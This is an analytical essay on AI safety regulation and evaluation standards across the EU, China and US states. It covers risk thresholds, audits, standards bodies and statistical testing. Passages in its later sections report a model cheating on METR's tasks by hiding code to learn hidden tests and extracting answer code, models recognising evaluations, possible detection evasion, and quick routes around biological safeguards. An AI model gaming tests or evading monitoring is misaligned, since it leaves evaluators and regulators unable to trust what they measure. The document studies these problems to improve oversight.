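In the absence of a federal law on AI safety, states have passed their own. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), approved that September, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name a standard or require developers to adopt one.

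The developer therefore selects the tests and sets the pass mark. But if its framework commits it to following a voluntary NIST guide when it tests for cyberattacks, the law requires it to do so, though it can later revise the framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have set a vague acceptance criterion by prohibiting the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 replaced that criterion with rules much closer to California's, and developers in both states choose their own tests and pass marks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers in New York and California must describe how they use outside evaluators but do not have to hire an auditor.

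### Audits in Illinois

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 315 goes further by requiring an independent audit every year.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

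1. given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
2. carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
3. evaded the control of its developer or user

These figures specify how severe the harm must be, but not how likely it can be before the developer has to withhold the model. The developer defines the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, and the law sets no minimum.

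The audits begin in 2028. The auditor must have access to experts in the safety of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models). It must not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee must not depend on the result. It can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid it to copy them or take them off the premises. The developer then publishes the audit report with redactions.

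Developers may eventually be able to comply by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state designates one. A developer that chooses this option breaks state law if it fails to meet the federal text. The federal text must have equivalent or stricter requirements for incident reporting and outside audits. NIST's voluntary testing guides would not qualify, because they do not require audits.

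### California's two laws on auditors

California's governor signed two further laws on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations". The agency must set up the system by January 2028. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

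Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an organisation applying to be a verifier tells the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for choosing applicants, and it must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law sets no pass mark and does not require developers to hire a verifier.

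Earlier versions of the bill would have done much more. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the original version would have allowed private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version would have created a state commission to write standards for auditors. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have published minimum standards and more advanced safety standards.

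Legislators removed the presumption and then the commission. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but is not conclusive. This is sensible while the methods are so unsettled, since a presumption would have protected developers based on tests that the certifiers had designed themselves. But by removing the commission, California lost the public body that would have written common criteria.

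The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the state must open a register by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not sell or conduct covered AI audits. SB 813 defines these as audits of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and may not negotiate for a job with the company they are auditing. AB 1405 helps determine who may carry out an audit but does not set a threshold that the model must meet.

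BSA, a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 in August 2025. It argued that AI auditing was "immature" and that the bill would cut short work on global standards. BSA had a point about the lack of agreed methods, but California can require auditors to be independent and free of conflicts of interest without knowing the best way to test a model.

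### What an auditor can audit against

In financial auditing, auditing standards govern how auditors gather evidence and reach an opinion, while accounting standards set out what a company's accounts should look like. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which covers how the audit is done. Frontier AI has no equivalent of accounting standards, so the auditor has to find its criteria elsewhere.

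The auditor can use the statute to check that the company has published a framework, covered all the required subjects and reviewed the document once a year. For nearly everything else, it has to use the framework itself. Akerman, a law firm, says the audits are meant to find out whether developers are "actually adhering to their stated protocols".

A company that makes precise commitments runs a greater risk of a bad audit than one that makes vague ones. For example, a company's framework might say that before every release it tests whether its model will help with biological weapons. If the auditor finds that the company skipped the test for one update because its engineers considered the changes minor, the auditor has to describe this clear deviation and recommend an improvement. If the framework had promised tests only "where appropriate", the auditor would have much less to report.

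US accountants' professional rules partly address this problem. When accountants give an opinion on something other than financial accounts, the rules require criteria that are objective and measurable, among other things. An auditor applying those rules could refuse to give a clean opinion on a framework too vague to check. But a threshold can be measurable and still far too high. If the company sets the threshold openly, runs the test and respects the result, the auditor can confirm compliance with the law without deciding whether the model is safe.

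Outside standards would help with the testing method sooner than with the threshold. If NIST or ISO published a detailed protocol for testing cyber capabilities and a company adopted it, the auditor could check the company's tests against a protocol the company did not write.

### The three systems compared

The table shows who decides each of the four parts of an evaluation duty, with separate rows for the two EU regimes.

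| | Who must test | Hazards covered | Method | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (duties postponed) | Provider, with a notified body for some products | Provider, within the Act's duty to protect health, safety and rights | Provider, following standards where they exist | Provider |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Provider, plus outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions | The code names four, and the provider adds others | Provider, under the code's general rules | Provider, subject to challenge by the AI Office |
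| China, public generative AI services | Provider or an assessor it hires | TC260 lists 31 | TC260 describes the sampling, and the provider writes the questions | TC260: 90% |
| California and New York, frontier models | Developer | Legislature defines catastrophic risk | Developer | Developer |
| Illinois, frontier models | Developer, with a yearly outside audit of compliance from 2028 | Legislature defines catastrophic risk | Developer | Developer |

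China could set a numerical standard partly because the hazards it covers are easier to check. A trained assessor can read an answer and decide whether it insults an ethnic group, though another might disagree about a borderline case. But an assessor cannot tell just by reading an answer about viruses whether it would help someone cause an outbreak.

TC260 could not solve this by adding biological weapons to its list as a thirty-second risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions included the minimum of 20 on biological weapons, a model could give dangerous help on all 20 and still score 99%. A separate pass mark of 90% for those questions would still allow two dangerous answers, and an attacker might need only one.

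## Who may decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable

In 2000, the European Commission wrote that judging an acceptable level of risk for society was "an eminently political responsibility". Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite this statement in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), where they object that the Commission's first draft of the Act would have handed important matters of public policy to standards bodies. The final Act still requires someone to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not specify who.

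### The case against leaving it to a committee

Part of the argument is about what standards bodies are for. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, point out that the main objective of standards under Regulation 1025/2012 is to define voluntary technical or quality specifications. The regulation allows standards to include levels of safety, so a committee can lawfully specify how strong a lift cable must be. But the right strength depends on how often a lift can be allowed to fall, and the regulation does not assign that decision to the committee.

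When ISO was planning a standard on social responsibility, its advisory group wrote that ISO "does not have the authority or legitimacy to set social obligations", and that this was the job of governments. The group recommended that ISO avoid issues that only politics could resolve. The resulting standard, ISO 26000, contains guidance but no requirements, so nobody can certify a company against it.

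Standards bodies also answer to their members, so the public cannot vote out JTC 21 for setting a lax limit, as it could a government. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, add that the European Parliament can object to harmonised standards but has no binding veto over them.

Catastrophic risk makes this worse because most of the victims would not be customers. A building owner who buys a lift has good reason to want a safe one, but a pandemic started with a model's help would kill people who had never used the model, many of them in countries with no vote in CEN. The developer would also go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims' families, so the threat of lawsuits does not make it account for the full harm.

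### Where the critics disagree

Most of the literature on the AI Act's standards is about fundamental rights, such as how much bias hiring software may have. Gornet and Maxwell argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024) that standards can show compliance with product safety rules but not with fundamental rights. On that view, a standards body might be suited to dealing with catastrophic risk, since product safety usually concerns deaths and injuries.

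Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that even technical safety standards involve value judgments about how much risk is acceptable, made under uncertainty. Their argument fits catastrophic risk from AI better than it fits ordinary product safety. Product safety committees can usually start from a level of risk that people have lived with for years, but AI has no such record for mass-casualty events.

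Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the real rule-making under the Act would probably happen in the standards, whereas Laux and colleagues expected the committees to avoid the hard questions and follow whatever consensus already existed. That would leave the decision to developers and users. Laux and colleagues mention a 52-member expert group on AI ethics that worked for nine months without agreeing on any uses of AI to rule out. So far their prediction has been more accurate, since JTC 21's draft on risk management lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable.

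Marta Cantero Gamito, a legal scholar, is more concerned with how the committees work. According to the editorial *The European Telecommunication Standards Institute (ETSI)*, she argues that in practice, the delegation means translating normative choices into technical requirements. The editorial interprets ETSI's exclusion from the AI request as a sign that standards bodies need inclusive procedures. But *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) denies that standards bodies legitimately represent society, and a more diverse committee would still be unelected. The paper also warns that if standards cover only procedures, companies may concentrate on following them and neglect the people at risk.

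*European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) questions whether the Commission has given up as much control as critics suggest. The Commission can decide which standards to request, reject the results and threaten to change the law that gives the standards bodies their role. In 2022, for example, the EU required that only national standards bodies make decisions on requested standards, after the Commission complained that some multinationals had too many votes, particularly in ETSI. Hennessy and Mügge also report that the EU acknowledges taking an unusually active part in working group discussions on AI, especially on fundamental rights.

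However, they agree with the critics that some questions, such as how much bias may remain in a system, are beyond the technical expertise of standards bodies. They also warn that too much interference could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation. The Commission can therefore insist on a stricter risk limit, but if it did so through a private committee, it would be hard for the public to see who had chosen the limit.

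### Safety integrity levels in IEC 61508

The best reply to the critics is that standards bodies already set targets for deadly risks, and have done so for decades. IEC 61508 is the usual example. It covers electronic safety systems, such as a sensor and valve that shut down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels, each with a range of permitted failure rates:

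| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for systems needed at most once a year | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour, for systems in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

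These are risk targets, and an IEC committee wrote them. But an engineer cannot tell from the table alone which level a particular reactor needs. She also has to know how often the danger arises and how often an accident would be tolerable.

Suppose the pressure in a reactor rises dangerously once every ten years, and an explosion would kill several workers. If the plant may explode no more than once in 50,000 years, the shutdown system may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which is level 3. If one explosion in 5,000 years is tolerable, the system may fail once in 500 times, so the same standard requires only level 2 for the same reactor.

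IEC 61508 defines tolerable risk as risk that is "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Its guidance refers users to sources such as the law, regulators' guidelines and agreements between the parties involved. In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should be considered intolerable if it was greater than 1 in 5,000 a year. The operator uses figures like this to work out the integrity level.

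Where no regulator has given a figure for acceptable risk, the plant's owner chooses one, so a private company sometimes decides, within legal limits. Under English case law dating back to 1949, an employer that must reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

IEC 61508 therefore supports the critics more than the reply. The committee provided a scale and the engineering methods for each level, but left others to decide how much risk is tolerable.

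Lifts are a better example for defenders of standards bodies. The European lift standard EN 81-20 sets a minimum integrity level for electronic safety devices, such as those that check whether the doors are locked. A standards committee chose that level, and manufacturers do not have to ask anyone what risk is tolerable. This works because lifts have a long accident record and the public broadly accepts their current level of safety. A committee on catastrophic AI risk would have no accepted level of safety to copy, so it would have to choose one for the first time.

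### Limits of remit

Even a committee willing to choose would face limits on what the EU and its standards bodies can do. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", so the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act can still regulate a commercial model that might help terrorists, because the model is on the EU market. But the probability of an attack depends on how many groups are trying to carry one out, and national intelligence services hold the best evidence about that and are unlikely to share it with JTC 21.

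Hennessy and Mügge note that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also require members to base technical regulations on international standards. Members are exempt where these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting human life. No ISO or IEC standard on AI sets a limit for catastrophic risk, so this rule does not yet restrict the EU. If ISO published a standard that let developers choose their own limits, a country whose companies disliked a stricter EU law could cite that standard in a trade dispute. The EU would have a decent defence, because in a 2002 case about sardine labels the WTO's Appellate Body required the complaining country to show that the international standard was effective and appropriate.

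According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), guidelines at ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC keep legal compliance out of standards to avoid creating trade barriers.

Product safety law starts from a product's intended use, so it also fits general-purpose models badly. An engineer choosing a shutdown valve for a reactor knows what the reactor contains and how often the pressure rises. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and the people who worry regulators most would use it for something its provider forbids. The AI Act avoids part of this problem by defining systemic risk through a model's capabilities and effects. But a standards committee would still have to decide which attackers and forms of misuse to include before it could calculate the risk.

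### From a yearly limit to a test

Suppose the EU legislature did set a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the annual chance that general-purpose models on the EU market enable an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The numbers in this example are invented.

If such an event killed exactly 1,000 people, this limit would mean an average of one death every ten years. Many ordinary products kill more people than that and remain on sale. A legislature might still want the limit because 1,000 deaths at once can overwhelm hospitals and frighten a whole country, and because the event might kill far more than 1,000. Deciding how much extra weight to give such disasters is a value judgement.

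The next step is to divide the limit. The legislature might reserve half of it for biological attacks and the rest for cyberattacks, loss of control and other hazards. If ten providers share the biological half equally, each gets 1 in 200,000 a year. An equal split would favour small providers and a split by number of users would favour large ones, and no measurement can show which is fair. If the law gave every provider the full 1 in 10,000 instead, the total risk would grow with each new provider.

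Someone then has to estimate how often a serious group would try to use one provider's model for a biological attack, and how much the model would help if it had no safeguards. Say there is one such attempt every five years, and the model's help would raise the attackers' chance of success by 0.5 percentage points. Without safeguards, the model would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a mass-casualty attack. To reduce that to 1 in 200,000, the safeguards would have to stop all but 1 in 200 of these attempts.

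The calculation is the same as for the reactor, with the safeguards in place of the shutdown valve. The safeguards' permitted failure rate would fall into level 2 of IEC 61508. If testers made about 600 independent attempts to get past them and none succeeded, the testers could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was no higher than 1 in 200, provided that their attempts resembled those of real attackers.

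| Step | Figure | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for all models together | 1 in 10,000 a year | Political |
| Share for biological attacks | 1 in 20,000 a year | Political |
| Share for one provider | 1 in 200,000 a year | Political |
| Serious attempts using its model | One every five years | Factual, with little public evidence |
| Increase in the attackers' chance of success | 1 in 200 | Factual, based on expert judgement |
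| Attempts that may get past the safeguards | 1 in 200 | Arithmetic |
| Size of the test | About 600 attempts, with no success | Technical |
| Confidence level | 95% | A choice about how cautious to be |

The two factual estimates matter as much as the political limit. If the model's help raised the attackers' chance of success by 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 200, the safeguards could be allowed to fail at most once in 2,000 attempts, and the test would need about 6,000 attempts. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten. A provider free to pick its preferred estimate could cut the test to a tenth of the size without breaking the law or changing the limit.

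A legislature that sets a limit therefore needs a rule for uncertainty. It could, for example, require the provider to use a pessimistic estimate or let a public body choose the estimate. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that uncertainty about high-risk AI should be resolved in favour of precaution. Doing so is also a political choice, and in this example it would affect the provider more than a small change to the limit. A standards body would then only have to specify how testers should make the 600 attempts and count the successes.

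### Four ways to divide the decision

*The legislature sets a number.* Since 2017, for example, Dutch law has set permitted flood probabilities for each stretch of the main flood defences, with the aim that by 2050 nobody behind them will face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood. This gives the limit the clearest democratic mandate. But it requires politicians to say publicly how much risk of death they will accept, and the EU legislature showed little willingness to do so in the AI Act. Parliament had proposed that risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", and the final text dropped "reasonably".

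*A regulator decides case by case.* *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that regulators should ultimately define how much risk is too much. It recommends that companies meanwhile set their own risk thresholds and use them to choose capability thresholds. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also want regulators to do more, mainly through detailed guidance or common specifications. Regulators aren't elected either, but ministers and parliaments can question them and change their powers. A regulator that judges models one at a time, after they are finished, will find it harder to refuse approval because the company has already spent so much money on the model. Publishing the criteria in advance would make refusal easier.

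*Developers set their own limits and disclose them.* Lawmakers in California and New York have chosen this approach, and the EU code's risk tiers are similar, although the AI Office can challenge them. Its defenders can fairly argue that developers know their models best, but developers also face competition. In January 2023, as OpenAI pulled ahead, Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to accept. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite this as an example of changing a risk limit for purely commercial reasons.

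Laux and colleagues propose a different kind of disclosure, in which standards would require providers to run a minimum set of tests and report the results, so that local decision-makers could set the ethical requirements themselves. This works for a hospital, which can compare the error rates of two diagnostic systems and reject both. But nobody can reject the risk of a pandemic in this way. People who live near a laboratory where someone misuses a model could read the developer's report and would still be exposed.

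*A standards body proposes a limit, and a public authority adopts it.* Bisconti and Galisai propose something similar, with thresholds in sector standards, which the Commission would then have to cite. This approach makes good use of the experts' knowledge, but the authority may reject a proposal without having a workable alternative, as happened with medical devices.

European law required manufacturers to reduce the risks of medical devices "as far as possible". The 2009 edition of ISO 14971 let manufacturers take cost into account. The European Commission objected in 2010, and the European edition of 2012 explained that EU law did not allow manufacturers to consider cost. The Commission was entitled to decide this. But a product can almost always be made a little safer at greater expense, and an industry group for notified bodies reported that manufacturers no longer knew where to stop.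 Some consultants advised their clients to record the economic side of risk in a separate document.

For catastrophic AI risk, the standards body could avoid this by offering several limits instead of one. It could identify the tests and safeguards a provider would need to meet a limit of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 a year, and publish the expected cost of each. The Commission or the legislature would then choose one and explain why. This approach would also fit the *Meroni* doctrine better, because a public institution would make the policy choice. The Commission would have to accept a larger role than it now claims, because the AI Act contains no limit to check a standard against.

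## Whether evaluation methods are settled enough to standardise

If a legislature chose a limit for catastrophic risk, someone would still have to test whether a model stays within it. A standards body can describe that test only if experts broadly agree on how to run it. The drafters of the AI Act knew that such agreement was often missing. Tamponi and colleagues point out that Article 15 has the Commission work with others on benchmarks and measurement methods because the field lacks both, even for ordinary robustness. Tests for dangerous capabilities are even newer than tests for robustness.

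### The Commission's checklist applied to a hacking test

The European Commission judges AI standards by a checklist it originally agreed with CEN and CENELEC to guide outside consultants. Under the checklist, a standard's text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable, and its requirements should apply to the product, not to a company's competence or resources. The Commission also says a standard should avoid interpreting the legal requirements.

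The Commission was describing standards for high-risk systems, but it would probably use the same checklist for a standard on general-purpose models. Suppose a committee wants to standardise a hacking test, in which a tester puts a model on a closed practice network of 20 computers and checks whether the model can retrieve a file from the last one.

A standards committee can remove the tester's discretion by fixing every setting, such as the number of attempts, the tools, the running time and the instructions, but its choices may be arbitrary. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten on average has a 10% chance of succeeding if the test allows one attempt, and a 65% chance if it allows ten. Attackers can usually try again, so ten is more realistic than one, but nobody knows whether the right number is ten or a thousand.

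Two laboratories testing the same model will rarely get exactly the same score, because language models choose their words partly at random and a long task can go wrong at any step. A standards committee could still accept some variation if it knew how large it was. Metal samples also vary, and ISO 5725, a standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, explains how to estimate the spread of results when several laboratories use the same method on the same material.

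Access to the model is a harder problem, because a second laboratory can repeat the test only if it gets the same version with the same safeguards switched off, and developers often replace their models within months.

Success in the hacking test is easy to verify, because the model either retrieves the file or does not. In a biological test, two virologists may disagree about whether a model's instructions would work, and they can't settle the matter by making the virus.

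The criterion about competence fits badly because the result depends on the tester as well as the model. A model may get the file when a skilled team writes the prompts, even if it failed with a less experienced team. Standards bodies normally cover the tester's competence in a separate document, such as ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories, and accreditation bodies check laboratories against it. They could do the same for AI evaluators, but they would need assessors who can recognise good elicitation, and few people can.

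Setting a pass mark is difficult under the checklist too. If the committee sets one, it is arguably interpreting a vague legal word such as "acceptable", but letting each provider set its own leaves room for arbitrary choices.

### How one scoring rule changed METR's result

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) reported that Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software setup. In one task, Sol concealed code in its intermediate submissions to find out which hidden tests its work had to pass. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

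METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Counting the attempts as failures makes sense because Sol did not do the tasks as METR set them. But finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is a skill that would be useful to a hacker, so there is also a case for counting them as successes. Leaving the attempts out avoids this choice, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

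The rule for scoring cheating also changes how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that under METR's usual rule, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, Sol's estimate is more than 20 times higher. A standard that required extra safeguards for models with estimates above 100 hours would therefore apply to Sol only under the second rule.

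A committee could adopt METR's usual rule. It would also have to standardise the wording of the tasks, since METR thinks that prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and keep the tasks the same for long enough to compare models. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. Its estimates for older models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random noise. The estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from about 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours 34 minutes.

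METR did not consider any of its three figures for Sol robust. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. This is a reasonable expert judgement, but another laboratory could not reproduce it by following a written procedure.

### Models that recognise tests, and tests with wrong answers

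A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Much more capable models have come out since. In one of them, Sol, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the evaluation environment.

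Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassured METR, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and OpenAI had told METR about it. METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. This is a problem for acceptance criteria, under which fewer failures normally count as a better result. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test cannot show whether this has happened, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

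The test questions can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024 after software developers had screened them for faults. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole set.

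A mathematics benchmark has had similar trouble. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems. In June 2026 it released a corrected version that fixed errors in 42% of the problems.

A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look weaker than it is. If the test measures a dangerous capability, this error could lead a company to release a model it should have held back. Specialists can check the answers to programming and mathematics questions. Errors may be at least as common in questions about making pathogens, because nobody should try out the answers and fewer people can see the questions.

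### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards fail less than once in every thousand dangerous requests. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough trials without a failure to bring this chance down to 5%:

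(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. A single failure does not necessarily refute the developer's claim, but the tester then needs over 50% more trials and must have fixed the number of trials in advance.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
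|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each answer, 3,000 trials take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Three million would take one person nearly 300 years. Software can do most of the judging, but if it wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand, people still have to check 3,000 false alarms.

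The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Testers often write one dangerous request and then have software rephrase it many times. If 3,000 trials come from 30 original requests, and the model responds the same way to every version of a request, the tester has only 30 independent results. With no failures, those results rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10, a hundred times the rate the developer claims.

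Even weaker similarity between results reduces the effective number of trials, which statisticians estimate as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number of versions of each request and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 100 versions of each request and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 275 independent trials, enough to rule out a failure rate of roughly 1 in 90.

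Real misuse also differs from a random sample of requests because attackers, unlike the samples in an HIV test, look for weaknesses in the safeguards. Even if each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That person can then reuse the successful prompt or post it online. Until the developer blocks it, the prompt may work nearly every time, even if the failure rate for ordinary users stays at 1 in 1,000.

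Evaluators can instead measure how much skilled effort getting past the safeguards takes. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts took about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. This measure is closer to what regulators need to know, but the result depends on how skilled the experts are, so it conflicts with the checklist's criterion about competence.

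Aviation has run into the same limits of testing. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody could run enough tests to show that software met the tiny failure rates required in aircraft. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets objectives for how engineers develop and check code but does not require a measured failure rate. Standards can thus be useful where testing alone cannot prove safety. But aircraft engineers can trace code to a written requirement, and nobody can yet do that with the billions of parameters in a language model.

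### Forty-one months for a standard, fourteen for a benchmark

About 41 months passed between the Commission's first request for AI standards and its first citation of one, EN 18286.

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest set of problems, was useful as a benchmark for about 14 months. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, and Epoch declared it saturated, meaning that models had become too good for it to measure further progress. At that pace, nearly three benchmarks in a row could become obsolete while a committee produced one standard. The four-year average that the Commission hopes to achieve with its new standardisation regulation would still be too slow, at more than three times the 14 months that Tier 4 lasted.

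The comparison is a little unfair to standards bodies. EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, so new models will not make it obsolete as quickly as they would a set of test questions. FrontierMath also measures mathematical ability rather than safety, and a safety test can remain useful even if it no longer shows which model is best. A low score on a test of basic hacking skills, for example, is good evidence that a model could not carry out an advanced attack. Once models score near 100%, though, the test can no longer rule out danger, and the developer needs a harder one.

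Specialists are also struggling to keep up. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, because its capacity is limited, it may measure a model some time after release or not at all. A law requiring METR's test before every release would need many more testers.

Keeping the test tasks out of the standard, as is done with the questions in a driving theory test, would help keep them secret. It would also make updates faster, because an outside body could change the tasks without a new vote on the standard.

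### International work on testing methods

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, has published several documents on testing. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, describes how to measure the performance of systems that sort things into categories, such as spam filters. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, from 2025, explains how to apply established software testing methods to AI. SC 42 has also been working on parts of the 42119 series that cover red teaming and generative systems that answer text prompts.

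Tamponi and colleagues found that ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which CEN and CENELEC have adopted as a European technical report, gives only an overview of methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. They expect a later part, ISO/IEC 24029-3, to include tests and metrics, but doubt that one addition can provide enough detail for so many different uses.

Governments have been comparing their testing methods. In November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean AI safety institutes led a pilot exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, covering general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. A larger group tested AI agents in 2025, with one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on cybersecurity. These tests were mainly meant to improve the testing methods, not to rank the models. The network behind both exercises is now called the International Network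 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Such exercises could eventually provide the evidence of reproducibility that the Commission's checklist requires. When laboratories compare methods for testing metal, an organiser sends each one the same material and calculates how far their results differ. Government institutes could do this with a fixed version of a model and a fixed set of tasks. They would have to publish the differences between their results, including embarrassing ones, so that a committee could judge whether the method was ready to standardise. So far they have run only a few exercises, mostly on abilities that are much easier to discuss openly than helping with biological weapons.

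### What a committee could standardise now

A committee could already write useful rules on several parts of an evaluation without deciding how dangerous a model may be.

A common reporting format could cover how testers treat cheating, as well as the attempts, tools and running time. If results depend heavily on this treatment, as they did for Sol, the format could require testers to report the result under each rule. This would stop a company from publishing only the result it preferred, though it would not make the results more reliable.

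The standard could require testers to report a confidence interval for every score, adjust for similar questions, and check a sample of the questions for errors, including some that the model answered correctly. NIST's work on uncertainty in benchmark scores would be a starting point. These rules fit the checklist well because another statistician can repeat the calculation.

METR tested Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and says it did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. To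 make evaluations more independent, a standard could require the contract to limit the developer's review to secrets and security, and to set a deadline for it.

To standardise elicitation effort, the committee could require a minimum working time, such as the code of practice's 20 days, and a record of what the testers tried. Testers could also double the model's computing budget at the end and report whether the score rose. If it rose sharply, they probably had not found the model's limit. This procedure can't guarantee that testers are skilled, but it makes a half-hearted test easier to spot.

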